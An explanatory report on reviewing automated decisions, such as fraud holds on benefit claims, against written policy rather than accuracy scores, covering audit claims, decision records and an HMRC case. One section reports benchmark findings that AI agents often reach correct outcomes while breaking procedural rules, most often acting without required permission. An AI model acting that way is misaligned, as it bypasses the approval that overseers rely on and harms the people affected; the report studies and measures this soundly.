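# What evidence is needed to review automated decisions beyond final scores

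## What a final score leaves out

Governments, banks and employers use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, a loan or a job. An organisation that runs such a system usually measures how well it performs, most often by the share of cases in which the output matched the correct answer. The organisation also has rules about what evidence counts, which facts about a person must play no part, and who has to sign. Reviewing automated decisions means checking them against those rules. The performance figure is poor evidence of compliance, because a system can get most answers right while breaking the rules it exists to apply.

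### Terms

An *automated decision* is an outcome for a person or a case that software produces, or that a human decides largely on the basis of the software's output. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes software that only supplies information on which a person later bases a decision, in whole or in part. Data protection law is narrower. In the UK, its special safeguards apply to significant decisions about a person made with no "meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, adds that software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule that a human chose, such as a shop's list of acceptable payment cards. An organisation can therefore sincerely deny that it makes automated decisions even if its staff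 spend all day working through a list that software produced.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of that gap for credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the court held that producing a probability that someone will meet future payments is already a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that number when it acts.

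A *final score* can mean a single number for one case, such as a probability, or a single number for a whole system, such as its accuracy over a year or its result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers). The two are easy to confuse. A case score of 0.9 is an estimate about one claimant, while an accuracy of 90% is the share of correct results across thousands of claimants, and neither shows which rules anyone followed.

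The *policy* is the stated version of the written rules that a decision should have followed. A *decision record* stores one decision's inputs, the versions in use, the rule applied, the output, any human step and the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an *audit* as a systematic evaluation, usually against criteria set beforehand. The auditor may be internal to the organisation, an outside contractor, or a third party that the organisation did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. *Independent validation* is testing by people who did not build the system and are free to report unfavourable results.

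An audit can establish only what the evidence supports. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditability" for the property of producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence. In the paper, a check can end in compliance, violation or, when the record lacks a field that the rule depends on, "undecidable".

### An agency with 96% accuracy

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a model to score every claim for risk of fraud. It holds payment on high-scoring claims while staff investigate, and pays the rest. Over one period, the model scores 40,000 claims, 800 of them fraudulent. The agency holds 2,000 and pays the other 38,000.

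| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Paid | 200 | 37,800 | 38,000 |
| Total | 800 | 39,200 | 40,000 |

The agency got 600 holds and 37,800 payments right, so its accuracy is 38,400 / 40,000, or 96%. Its *precision*, the share of holds that were correct, is 600 / 2,000, or 30%. Its *recall*, the share of frauds that it held, is 600 / 800, or 75%.

The model's 96% accuracy is lower than the 98% a clerk would get by paying every claim without opening the file (39,200 right out of 40,000). The clerk's score is the *trivial baseline*, the score of a method that ignores the case. It beats the model because fraud is rare here (2% of claims) and because the model wrongly holds 1,400 honest claims to stop 600 fraudulent ones. The model isn't useless, since the clerk's recall is zero. Whether stopping 600 frauds is worth making 1,400 honest people wait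 for their money depends on how much harm a missed fraud and a delayed payment each do. Probably nobody at the agency would consider these errors equally bad, but accuracy counts them equally.

The example also assumes that the agency knows about the 200 frauds it paid. Real agencies lack this knowledge because investigators look into held claims but rarely into paid ones. They can therefore calculate their precision fairly directly, but they have to estimate the other figures.

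### Four rules that the figure cannot settle

The agency's policy has four rules.

- **R1.** Income evidence must be at most 365 days old at the claim date.
- **R2.** Nationality must not affect the decision.
- **R3.** A caseworker must approve each hold before the notice goes out.
- **R4.** A hold needs reasonable grounds for doubt.

A second agency could break R1, R2 and R3 and still have exactly the same table, with 96% accuracy and the same precision and recall. Nobody could tell the two agencies apart by their scores. The second agency's model could read payslips from two years ago and add to the risk score of foreign nationals. Its software could send the hold notices at midnight, with a caseworker approving the batch only the next morning.

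The midnight batch would also fail the ICO's draft test of meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants a human to step in every time, before the organisation applies the decision to a person and while a change is still possible. It considers occasional spot checks insufficient, and it tells organisations to record how the human took part.

The 1,400 wrong holds didn't necessarily lack the reasonable grounds that R4 requires. Whether grounds were reasonable depends on what the agency knew when it stopped the money, not on whether it later found fraud. If the agency stopped a payment because a payslip looked forged, and the payslip proved genuine, the hold counts among the 1,400 but may well have satisfied R4. A hold based only on a high score may have violated R4, even if the claimant turned out to be committing fraud and the hold was counted among the 600 successes.

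Cobbe and colleagues explain that judicial review in English courts generally examines how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. Decision-makers must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they may not rely on factually inaccurate information. A benefits agency's accuracy figure would not show whether it had met these requirements.

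### How often a right answer hides a broken rule

Researchers have measured how often this happens with AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and contacting people.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases, built from real patient-advocacy work, in which an agent has to get care or equipment for a patient by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Software checks each action as the agent takes it, for example whether the patient consented before the records went out and whether a confirmed source supported the fact on the form. Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents reached every required outcome 921 times, but in 254 of those 921 runs (28%) they broke at least one procedural rule. The most common failure, in 164 runs, was acting without a necessary permission, which is close to what R3 forbids.

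The rules also changed how the models compared. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When Vasudevan and colleagues counted only the runs that also kept the rules, both models scored 52.5%. With 47 cases, the margin on that figure is more than ten points either way. The figure may also overstate both models' performance, because the grade leaves out 134 conduct rules that require judgement about the transcript.

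Other measurements vary widely. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reaches through procedural violations, and puts it at about 27% of GPT-5's successes and as much as 78% of a Mistral model's on airline tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect outcome score. That 83% overstates the problem, because it counts writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message as a violation, which happened in 128 of 140 Claude runs. The protocol forbids this, but it is hard to see how it harms the customer.

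On one airline test, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only 1 of 152 successful runs with its policy gate on and 10 of 189 with the gate off. The test judges success by comparing the final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change often fails the task as well. The rate was higher for another model, which broke a written clause in 17 of 98 passing runs on the same test.

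How much a final score misses therefore depends largely on whether breaking a rule also makes the end state wrong. At the benefits agency, it often wouldn't. A hold that a caseworker approves eight hours late is counted in the same cell of the table as one approved on time.

A test can also mark a decision wrong when it follows the policy, either because the *reference answer* (the decision the test treats as correct) is faulty or because the scoring program misreads a good answer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks that test decisions made under written policies. In a tax benchmark, the form instructs the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result. The program that computed the reference answers skipped that instruction, so the scorer rejected the correct answer of $703 owed and accepted a $387 refund instead.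 Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

In another benchmark, the scorer deleted decimal points from amounts, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai fixed the scorer and rescored the same answers, acceptance rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. They picked their benchmarks deliberately and do not estimate how common such faults are.

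One reference program reached the right total by misapplying the law. It counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer herself. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the total was still the correct $4,000.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether the agency's decisions are sound may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is usually little help with the others.

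A claimant whose payments have stopped wants to know whether that decision followed the policy, and so does a court that hears her case. The evidence is the record of her claim: the date on the income document, the model's inputs, the grounds for the hold, and the times of the approval and the notice. Totals do not answer her question, because even if the agency followed R3 in 1,990 of its 2,000 holds, hers may be one of the other ten. The record is not always available. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because intellectual property protected the third-party system.

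*Did all the decisions in a period follow it?* An internal reviewer or a regulator asks this question. One file without a breach is little evidence about the other 1,999 holds, so they need the records of every decision, or a sample large enough to keep the margin of error tolerable. They also need the records of the 38,000 paid claims, because R1 and R2 apply to those too and claimants who are paid seldom complain. Some breaches may be visible only across many decisions. For example, a run of holds on foreign nationals may stand out even though a single one would not.

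Before signing, a buyer has to ask how the system will behave in conditions it has not yet met, and a regulator may ask the same before a launch. Past records alone are not enough to answer this. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour, from prospective audits, which auditors run before deployment or on situations that have not yet arisen. A prospective audit needs tests, and a test score depends on the test conditions.

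The British tax authority, HMRC, found in 2025 that past results can be a poor guide to new cases. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot in which HMRC used flight records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC suspended 3,656 payments while it asked for proof of residence, judged 61% of those claimants ineligible, and projected a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The 61% is a precision figure, like the invented agency's 30%. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some claimants may have been counted as ineligible only because they did not respond.

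Before the wider rollout, staff dropped the main check protecting honest claimants, a search of payroll records for signs of a UK job, because the project's temporary workers lacked the experience to do it. The pilot's figures therefore came from a different process from the one HMRC rolled out. The flight data also covered five years instead of the pilot's twelve months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun because the match rate had stayed about the same. By October 2025 HMRC had suspended 23,794 payments, and it later confirmed 59% of those claimants as eligible. On the auditors' closest like-for-like count, the ineligible share fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, after problems began, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

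HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. The exercise probably still counts as automated decision-making under the wider definition, since staff worked from a computer match. During the rollout, HMRC tracked compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but it had no direct measure of how claimants fared. It could not give the National Audit Office an average time for reinstating a payment.

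## Turning a policy into claims that records can settle

Suppose the benefits agency tells a newspaper, "We never hold a claim on stale evidence." A reviewer can't check this against the files until she decides how old evidence must be to count as stale, which holds the statement covers and which documents would prove it wrong. She has to decide these points before she opens any record, because if she decided them while reading, she would know which answers clear the agency.

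### The parts of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the decision rule, meaning what evidence leads to what verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test as worded, regardless of what the records show. The value of a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The definition is meant for AI agents, but it works equally well for a scoring model.

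Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants giving assurance on something other than past financial statements. Before accepting such a job, the accountant must determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether she can expect to get the evidence she needs. Suitable criteria must, among other things, be reliable enough that different practitioners using them would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If there is a problem with the criteria or the evidence that the client cannot fix, the accountant must normally turn the job down. An auditor could do the same when a vendor asks her to certify that its system is "fair".

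Here is the agency's sentence rewritten as an auditable claim.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "We never hold a claim on stale evidence." |
| Policy and version | Rule R1, version 4: income evidence must be at most 365 days old at the claim date. Age runs from the issue date printed on the document to the day the claimant submitted the form. |
| Actions and period | All 2,000 holds that the agency placed from 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
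| Records and writers | Submission dates (claims system); copies of income documents (document store); list of the documents used for each claim (scoring software); list of stopped payments (the bank that pays the benefits) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if any hold used a document more than 365 days old. Supported if the bank's list shows no hold missing from the agency's records and every hold used only documents within the limit. Otherwise undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing records. |
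| Out of reach | Whether the documents were genuine |

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It covers three months instead of "never", and it covers only income documents, so a hold based on a five-year-old address would pass. The agency should therefore publish the rewritten version next to any verdict. Under the IAASB standard, criteria designed for one engagement are unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its intended readers.

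### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

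A claim about all 2,000 holds is much easier to contradict than to support. Suppose one hold used a payslip dated 10 January 2025 for a claim submitted on 12 January 2026. The payslip was 367 days old, so the claim about all 2,000 holds is false. This is true even if half of the other files are missing, and finding them could not change it. If 1,999 files support the claim about all the holds and the last one is missing, that claim is undecidable.

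Zhao and colleagues prove the second point by imagining two possible histories. The missing payslip was 100 days old in one and 400 days old in the other. The surviving records are identical in both, so any method that uses only those records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable". The same reasoning applies to a hold that never reached the agency's files, which is why the worksheet includes a list kept by the bank.

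One exception in 2,000 is a harsh standard. Zhao and colleagues borrow only the structure of an assurance engagement and leave aside materiality, sampling and auditor independence, which accountants would have to deal with.

An error is *material* if it is big enough to matter to the people relying on the report. Under the IAASB standard, the accountant concludes only that a statement is right "in all material respects", and she can give a qualified conclusion that is favourable "except for" a problem she describes. The agency could get a similar effect by claiming a maximum rate of stale holds. Suppose the reviewer finds that 1,880 holds complied with R1, 30 broke it and 90 lack the document. The share of stale holds is then between 30 / 2,000, or 1.5%, and 120 / 2,000, or 6%. That contradicts "never" and "at most 1%", but supports "at most 10%". The reviewer can't settle "at most 5%" without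 establishing either that at least 20 of the 90 holds complied or that more than 70 did not.

One stale payslip in a *sample* is enough to contradict "never". A sample cannot support "never", because the holds outside it might include an exception, but it can support a rate with a margin of error. The definition does not guarantee *independence*, since the agency could write itself an easy claim and hire a friendly auditor to check it. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the report's intended users helped choose the criteria. Here that would mean the regulator, or perhaps a group representing claimants.

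### When a required field is missing

A large log can still be useless for checking a particular rule. Nian and colleagues prove this for structural policies, their term for rules that a machine can check. Such a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every record that could help decide it (Proposition 1).

Deciding R1 requires both the date of the income document and the date of the claim. If none of the records that bear on R1 for a given hold contains the document date, nobody can decide R1 from those records, even by combining them. More log entries would help only if one of them contained that date.

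Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but its practical effect is large. If the agency's software discards document dates when it reads a payslip, and the agency keeps no copies, later analysis of the same records cannot recover the dates, and R1 may become undecidable for all 2,000 holds.

The proof depends entirely on the word "required", and whether a field is required can vary from case to case. If the agency received a payslip 400 days before the claim, the payslip was at least 400 days old and the hold broke R1, whatever date was printed on the payslip. If the payslip arrived 50 days before the claim, the date of receipt doesn't show whether the hold broke R1.

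Incomplete records can also settle a rule that offers alternatives. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives an example based on US health privacy law. A hospital may send a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented beforehand. If the log shows that consent, the rule was met even if nobody recorded the purpose. The paper's method marks each basic fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the rule as the log allows, and outputs the rest for a later check. A reviewer can do the same by hand, checking whether the records satisfy another of the rule's alternatives before she declares a hold undecidable.

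### Sorting rules by the evidence they need

The agency's four rules need different kinds of evidence.

| Rule | Kind of rule | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| R1: income evidence at most 365 days old | Recorded value | Two dates and a subtraction |
| R2: nationality must not affect the decision | Influence | The model's inputs, and tests of what changes its output |
| R3: a caseworker approves each hold before the notice | Order and approval | An approval tied to that hold, and the times of the approval and the notice |
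| R4: reasonable grounds for doubt | Judgment | The grounds on file at the time, and a person to assess them |

Software can check R1 for every claim overnight, but it checks only what is in the record. Garg and colleagues point out that a machine-readable label on a message may not match the message's contents. Similarly, a scanner can misread a date.

R2 is about cause and effect, which a log of inputs and outputs seldom settles. The log might show that the model never received anyone's nationality. But the model may have received the language of the application form, which could carry much of the same information. The reviewer needs to know how a different input would have changed the output, so she has to run tests or compare many decisions.

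There are two ways to break R3, and they need different evidence. If the approval came after the notice, the two times prove the violation. If the reviewer finds no approval, she can report a violation only if the approval log is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the caseworker may have approved the hold without the log recording it. For Nian and colleagues, how to tell a skipped step from an unrecorded one is an open problem. They suggest that systems may need to log explicitly when each phase begins and ends. An entry such as "review closed, no approval" would be much more useful to the reviewer than a missing entry, which could mean either.

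A person has to apply R4, but software can check whether somebody wrote down grounds for the hold and whether they did so before the payment stopped. The timing matters because reasons are easy to invent afterwards. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones. A reviewer applying R4 could adopt the same restriction. Reviewers must still judge whether the grounds were reasonable, and they will sometimes disagree.

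Records may often contain little explanation to judge. Brandes also examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

Garg and colleagues examined how much of a real policy software can check, using the 84 clauses of the US health privacy rule that govern the sending of information. They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The remaining clauses, about half, seem to have a substantial share of conditions that only people can decide. These are the authors' own estimates for one law, and a benefits policy may be easier or harder to check.

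### Unclear, conflicting and changed rules

The worksheet defines the claim date as the day the claimant submitted the form. Suppose version 4 had left the term undefined, and the claimant with the 367-day-old payslip had started filling in the form three days before she submitted it. Counting from the day she started, the payslip was 364 days old and the hold complied. The reviewer can apply both readings to all 2,000 holds. Most will probably get the same verdict under both, so the ambiguity doesn't affect them. For the rest, the policy's owner has to choose a reading, preferably without seeing which holds would comply under each.

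R3 has a similar gap. It requires a caseworker to approve each hold, but it doesn't specify whether one click may approve 300 of them. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, the policy allows one approval to cover a batch of documents if the approval lists them. Better logging cannot fix unclear wording, so reviewers should report whether a hold is undecidable because a record is missing or because the rule is unclear. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, similarly labels each inconclusive result as either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty.

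Rules can also conflict. For example, another instruction might require the agency to send a hold notice within 24 hours of a high score. On a Saturday with no caseworker on duty, the agency would have to break either that instruction or R3. If the policy ranks the two rules, the reviewer applies the ranking. If it doesn't, she should report separately on whether the agency followed each rule and record that it couldn't have followed both. She shouldn't decide for herself which rule takes priority after seeing what the agency did. The agency's record should show which rule it followed and who made that choice.

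If a rule changes during the period, the claim has to be split. Suppose version 5 cuts the limit in R1 to 180 days from 1 February. A claimant submits a form on 20 January with a payslip that is 200 days old, and the agency holds her claim on 5 February. The hold complies with version 4 but breaks version 5. The policy must therefore specify both when version 5 takes effect and whether the date of the claim or the date of the hold determines which version applies. Otherwise, the agency could defend each hold under whichever version suited it.

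### Who bears the burden of a silent record

When the record needed to tell whether an agency followed its policy is missing, either the agency or the claimant has to bear the consequences. Counting the missing record as a violation blames an agency whose storage failed for holds that may have been proper. But if a missing record has no consequences, the claimant gets no redress because of a file that only the agency could have kept.

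Zhao and colleagues work through a case in which a company lost an approval log while moving its data. They argue against treating the missing record as a violation, because the approval may have happened even though no surviving record shows it. They call the action undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. They leave for discussion whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

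Accountants make a similar distinction between missing evidence and evidence of a misstatement. Under the IAASB standard, an accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies her conclusion, declines to give one, or withdraws. An adverse conclusion requires a misstatement, which missing evidence does not establish. Counting missing documents as violations could also distort the reported violation rate. In the example with 30 stale holds and 90 missing documents, it would raise the rate from 1.5% to 6%.

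The opposing case is mainly about incentives. If an "undecidable" finding has no consequences for the agency, an agency that knows 30 of its holds broke R1 would do better to lose those files than to keep them. The agency also chooses what to log, while the claimant cannot produce the agency's internal records. *Operational Identity* (2026), which sets out an audit of how systems decide that two things are the same, takes a moderate version of this view. It doesn't treat an "indeterminate" verdict as a failure, but gives the system the same standing as one that nobody has examined. Grouping such systems with those that passed would let a system that nobody can inspect look compliant.

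Courts have taken intermediate positions. According to Brandes, EU law treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. In the US, when an agency's explanation is too thin for a court to review, the remedy is a fuller explanation from the agency.

The EU approach seems the better model for the benefits agency because it separates the finding from its consequences. The reviewer can accurately report that R1 is undecidable for 90 holds. The policy can then add a rule that a hold lapses if the agency cannot produce the income document behind it within, say, ten days. This makes the agency responsible for its own poor records without requiring anyone to report a violation that may not have happened. The rule would need an exception for claimants who never sent the document, since the agency didn't cause that gap.

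Such a rule also gives the agency a reason to keep everything indefinitely, including personal data it has no other need for. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this tension with data protection law but do not resolve it. For records that a second party keeps, Zhao and colleagues recommend storing only the fields the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. An agency can follow that advice for its own records only if it writes its decision rules before it designs its logs.

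## What the record of each decision must contain

The agency's four rules already imply some of what the record must contain. Checking R1 requires two dates, and checking R3 requires an approval and two times. But people will also need information that no rule mentions. A claimant needs to know where to send an objection, and an official in another department may need to know whether "held" means that the agency has found fraud. The record must therefore contain what people need for every use they will make of it, including checking it against the policy.

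### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* when the people running it record enough for others to assess it afterwards. They divide the process into four stages, starting with the choice to commission a system, well before any single decision.

| Stage | Steps | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The system's purpose and justification; risks found and what the organisation did about them; contracts, including any right to audit the supplier |
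| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from; why the developers chose each input; training settings; test results and the definition of success |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff procedures; inputs, outputs, versions and times; what staff saw and did; how the person learned of the decision |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who audited the system, why, and what changed; what the organisation released and to whom |

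Even someone reviewing a single hold needs records from the early stages. The record of a claim can show that its score exceeded the agency's threshold, but the reasons for choosing that threshold are in the documents from model building, if they exist. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a US model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to get a medium or high risk rating. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a model can't satisfy both definitions of fairness at once, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose and why.

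Cobbe and colleagues want records of what actually happened during the decision-making stage, because daily practice often departs from the manual. For example, an agency's manual may require a caseworker to approve each notice, but its system may send notices at midnight, when no caseworker is there to approve them.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. Doing so takes vast storage, creates a store of personal data that could leak or attract police interest, and can make the useful entries hard to find. Some organisations may hide entries this way on purpose, while others don't consider who will read the records. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for information that is relevant to the likely reader, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They deliberately leave record formats to later guidance, so these tests, though sensible, don't specify which fields the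 agency should create.

### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes, an independent researcher, proposes contents for the record of a single decision. The proposal is a preprint, and nobody has yet tested whether people review decisions better with such records. It calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

- explain why the decision came out as it did
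- bound it, meaning know what others may and may not rely on it for
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and tests whether each is needed. If a record leaves any one of them unanswered, at least one of the uses is no longer possible. Here are the questions, slightly reworded, with the agency's answers for an invented claim, number 20417.

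| Question | Needed to | Entry for claim 20417 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Scoring model 2.3 flagged the claim for a hold at 09:14 on 20 January 2026, with a score of 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80 |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | A high score proves nothing, and the payslip looked genuine |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Claim form submitted 19 January; one payslip issued 14 November 2025 (copy stored); the model's input values; company register extract; copy of the caseworker's screen |
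| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Caseworker 17, who approved the hold at 14:20 on 21 January |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Policy version 4. R1: payslip 66 days old. R4: the employer named on the payslip closed in August 2025 (grounds written at 14:12) |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | January payment on hold until 18 February, or until a caseworker accepts new evidence |
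| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the claimant committed fraud or that the payslip is a forgery |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The register entry is correct and concerns the same employer |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision? | Re-derive | The score, yes, from the stored inputs and model 2.3; the caseworker's judgment, no |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | The claimant can send other proof of employment, or dispute the register entry, to the review team, where a different caseworker decides |
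| Later events | | Payment stopped at 14:21; notice sent at 16:05 |

The last row is an addition, since none of the ten questions covers when the agency told the claimant. R3 depends on that information, and Cobbe and colleagues include it under "consequences".

One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, to guard against reasons invented afterwards. The check relies on a timestamp, which somebody could have falsified.

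### Deleting one entry at a time

The removal test also applies to the agency's rules. Suppose the agency loses one entry from the record of claim 20417 and the reviewer has no other source for it.

| Lost entry | Rule affected | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Income documents used, with copies | R1 | Nobody can tell how old they were |
| Model version, or input values | R2 | Nobody can test the model that scored this claim on what it received |
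| Copy of the caseworker's screen | R2 | The screen may have displayed the claimant's nationality |
| Identity of the approver | R3 | The approval may have come from a software account |
| Time of approval, or time of notice | R3 | Either could have come first |
| Grounds for doubt | R4 | There is nothing to assess |
| Time at which the caseworker wrote the grounds | R4 | She may have thought of them after the payment stopped |

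In each case, it becomes impossible to decide whether the rule was followed. R2 differs slightly from the others because even the complete record only makes the necessary tests possible. If the screen displayed nationality, no entry could prove that the caseworker ignored it.

Other losses do less damage. Without the submission date, the reviewer can't calculate the payslip's exact age under R1. But the claimant must have submitted the form before the model scored it on 20 January, when the payslip was 67 days old. The payslip was therefore at most 67 days old at submission, and the hold complied with R1. If the payslip had been 370 days old on the day of scoring, the reviewer couldn't have decided whether the hold complied without the submission date. An agency therefore can't drop a field just because a few test cases didn't need it.

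The reviewer can still check all four rules if the score of 0.91 is lost. She can recalculate it from the model version and the inputs, but she cannot confirm that her result matches the original.

No rule depends on the answers to questions 7 and 10 either, so an agency that derived its record from R1 to R4 alone would leave them out. Without those answers, another department might treat the claimant as a fraudster, and she might not know where to object.

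### What software can check

Brandes separates four properties of a record. *Conformance* means the record has the right structure, its necessary fields are filled, and its parts agree, all of which software can check. *Adequacy* means the entries are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. If the caseworker had written "risk indicators present" as her grounds, the field would be full but nobody could assess the hold. *Fidelity* means the record is true, for example that caseworker 17 did consult the company register before she approved the hold. *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

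A record must be adequate and faithful to be sufficient, but the decision it describes can still be wrong. In an invented example from Brandes, a rule applied only to changes made after a study began. The system applied the rule to an earlier change, and the record gave both dates accurately. A reader who checked those dates against the rule would find the mistake.

Many systems check records against a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the type of data in each. To see what such a check misses, Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, giving each variant one defect. The schema check rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which an important field was blank, a field specific to the subject was missing, or two parts contradicted each other.

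Those counts depend on how Brandes designed the schema and the defects, so they don't estimate how often schema checks miss faults in real records. A more telling result is that the schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Brandes wrote three more checks to catch, together with the schema check, every seeded defect, and they did. All four checks still accepted a record that falsely reported a split vote as unanimous. Detecting that would require a second record from someone else, such as the log of the platform where people voted.

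The four checks also passed the sample records that came with Brandes's own format, even though those records used identical text about challenges for five unrelated kinds of decision. An agency could catch such boilerplate by comparing records. If 400 holds in a month give the same sentence as their grounds, a reviewer should probably read some of those files.

### A public format put to the test

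Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms send affected users a statement of reasons and file a version of it in a public database. Brandes graded that database's 35-field format against the ten questions.

The format can fully record the material used, who decided, the rule and how it applied, and the resulting status. It can only partly record what someone asserted and what the status does not establish. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat it, or how to challenge it.

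The database may not need to include the challenge route. The Act requires platforms to include it in the statement they send to the user, who needs it. The database is for public scrutiny and must exclude personal data. The benefits agency might likewise keep a full record, send the claimant most of it, and publish only totals.

Free text could fill the gaps, but it rarely did in the 25 real statements that Brandes examined. Only two touched on any of the four missing answers. One described the user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least suggests that the matter was not settled. The other contained instructions for a host on how to get short-term listings back.

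Eighteen statements didn't explain why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The two readings differ over statements such as the rejection of a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue", which gives a reason but doesn't identify what was wrong with the photograph. One statement passed on both readings, a notice that a browser extension had been removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use.

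The stricter reading emerged only after the first 13 statements, so Brandes treats the results under the original rule as the main ones. A second language model reviewed the first one's grades before Brandes checked them, but no independent person has repeated the work. The sample of 25 statements can't show how common poor explanations are, because 23 of them came from a single day and the database holds more than 4.7 billion.

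Making a field compulsory ensures that people enter something, but not that they enter the information required. One platform entered "VIDE", the French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had copied in the date of the decision so that the form would upload. The benefits agency should expect similar entries if it makes "grounds" a compulsory field for a caseworker who has forty holds to approve in a morning.

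### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent may take many steps on the way to one decision, and the step that broke a rule may not appear in a record of the outcome. Nian and colleagues define several measures of how much of an agent's run survives in its records. Four of them bear on the contents:

- *Action coverage rate*: the number of policy-relevant actions with any entry in the record, divided by the number that took place.
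- *Record fidelity*: for each action in the record, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect that survive, averaged over those actions.
- *Lifecycle phase coverage*: the number of phases visible in the record, such as a retry or an approval, divided by the number that occurred.
- *Gap burden*: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time.

"Record fidelity" here concerns whether the fields are present. Brandes uses "fidelity" for whether they are true.

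Suppose the benefits agency lets an agent prepare hold notices. In one run, the agent looks up five documents and drafts a notice. A policy check rejects the draft because it cites no evidence for the agency's doubt. The agent fetches the company register extract and attaches it, a caseworker approves the notice, and the agent sends it. The run has ten steps in six phases, all relevant to the policy. The log omits the rejection and the approval. Of the eight steps it records, six have all five necessary fields and two have only two.

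| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Record fidelity | (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.4) / 8 | 85% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Gap burden | 1 + 1 | 2 steps |

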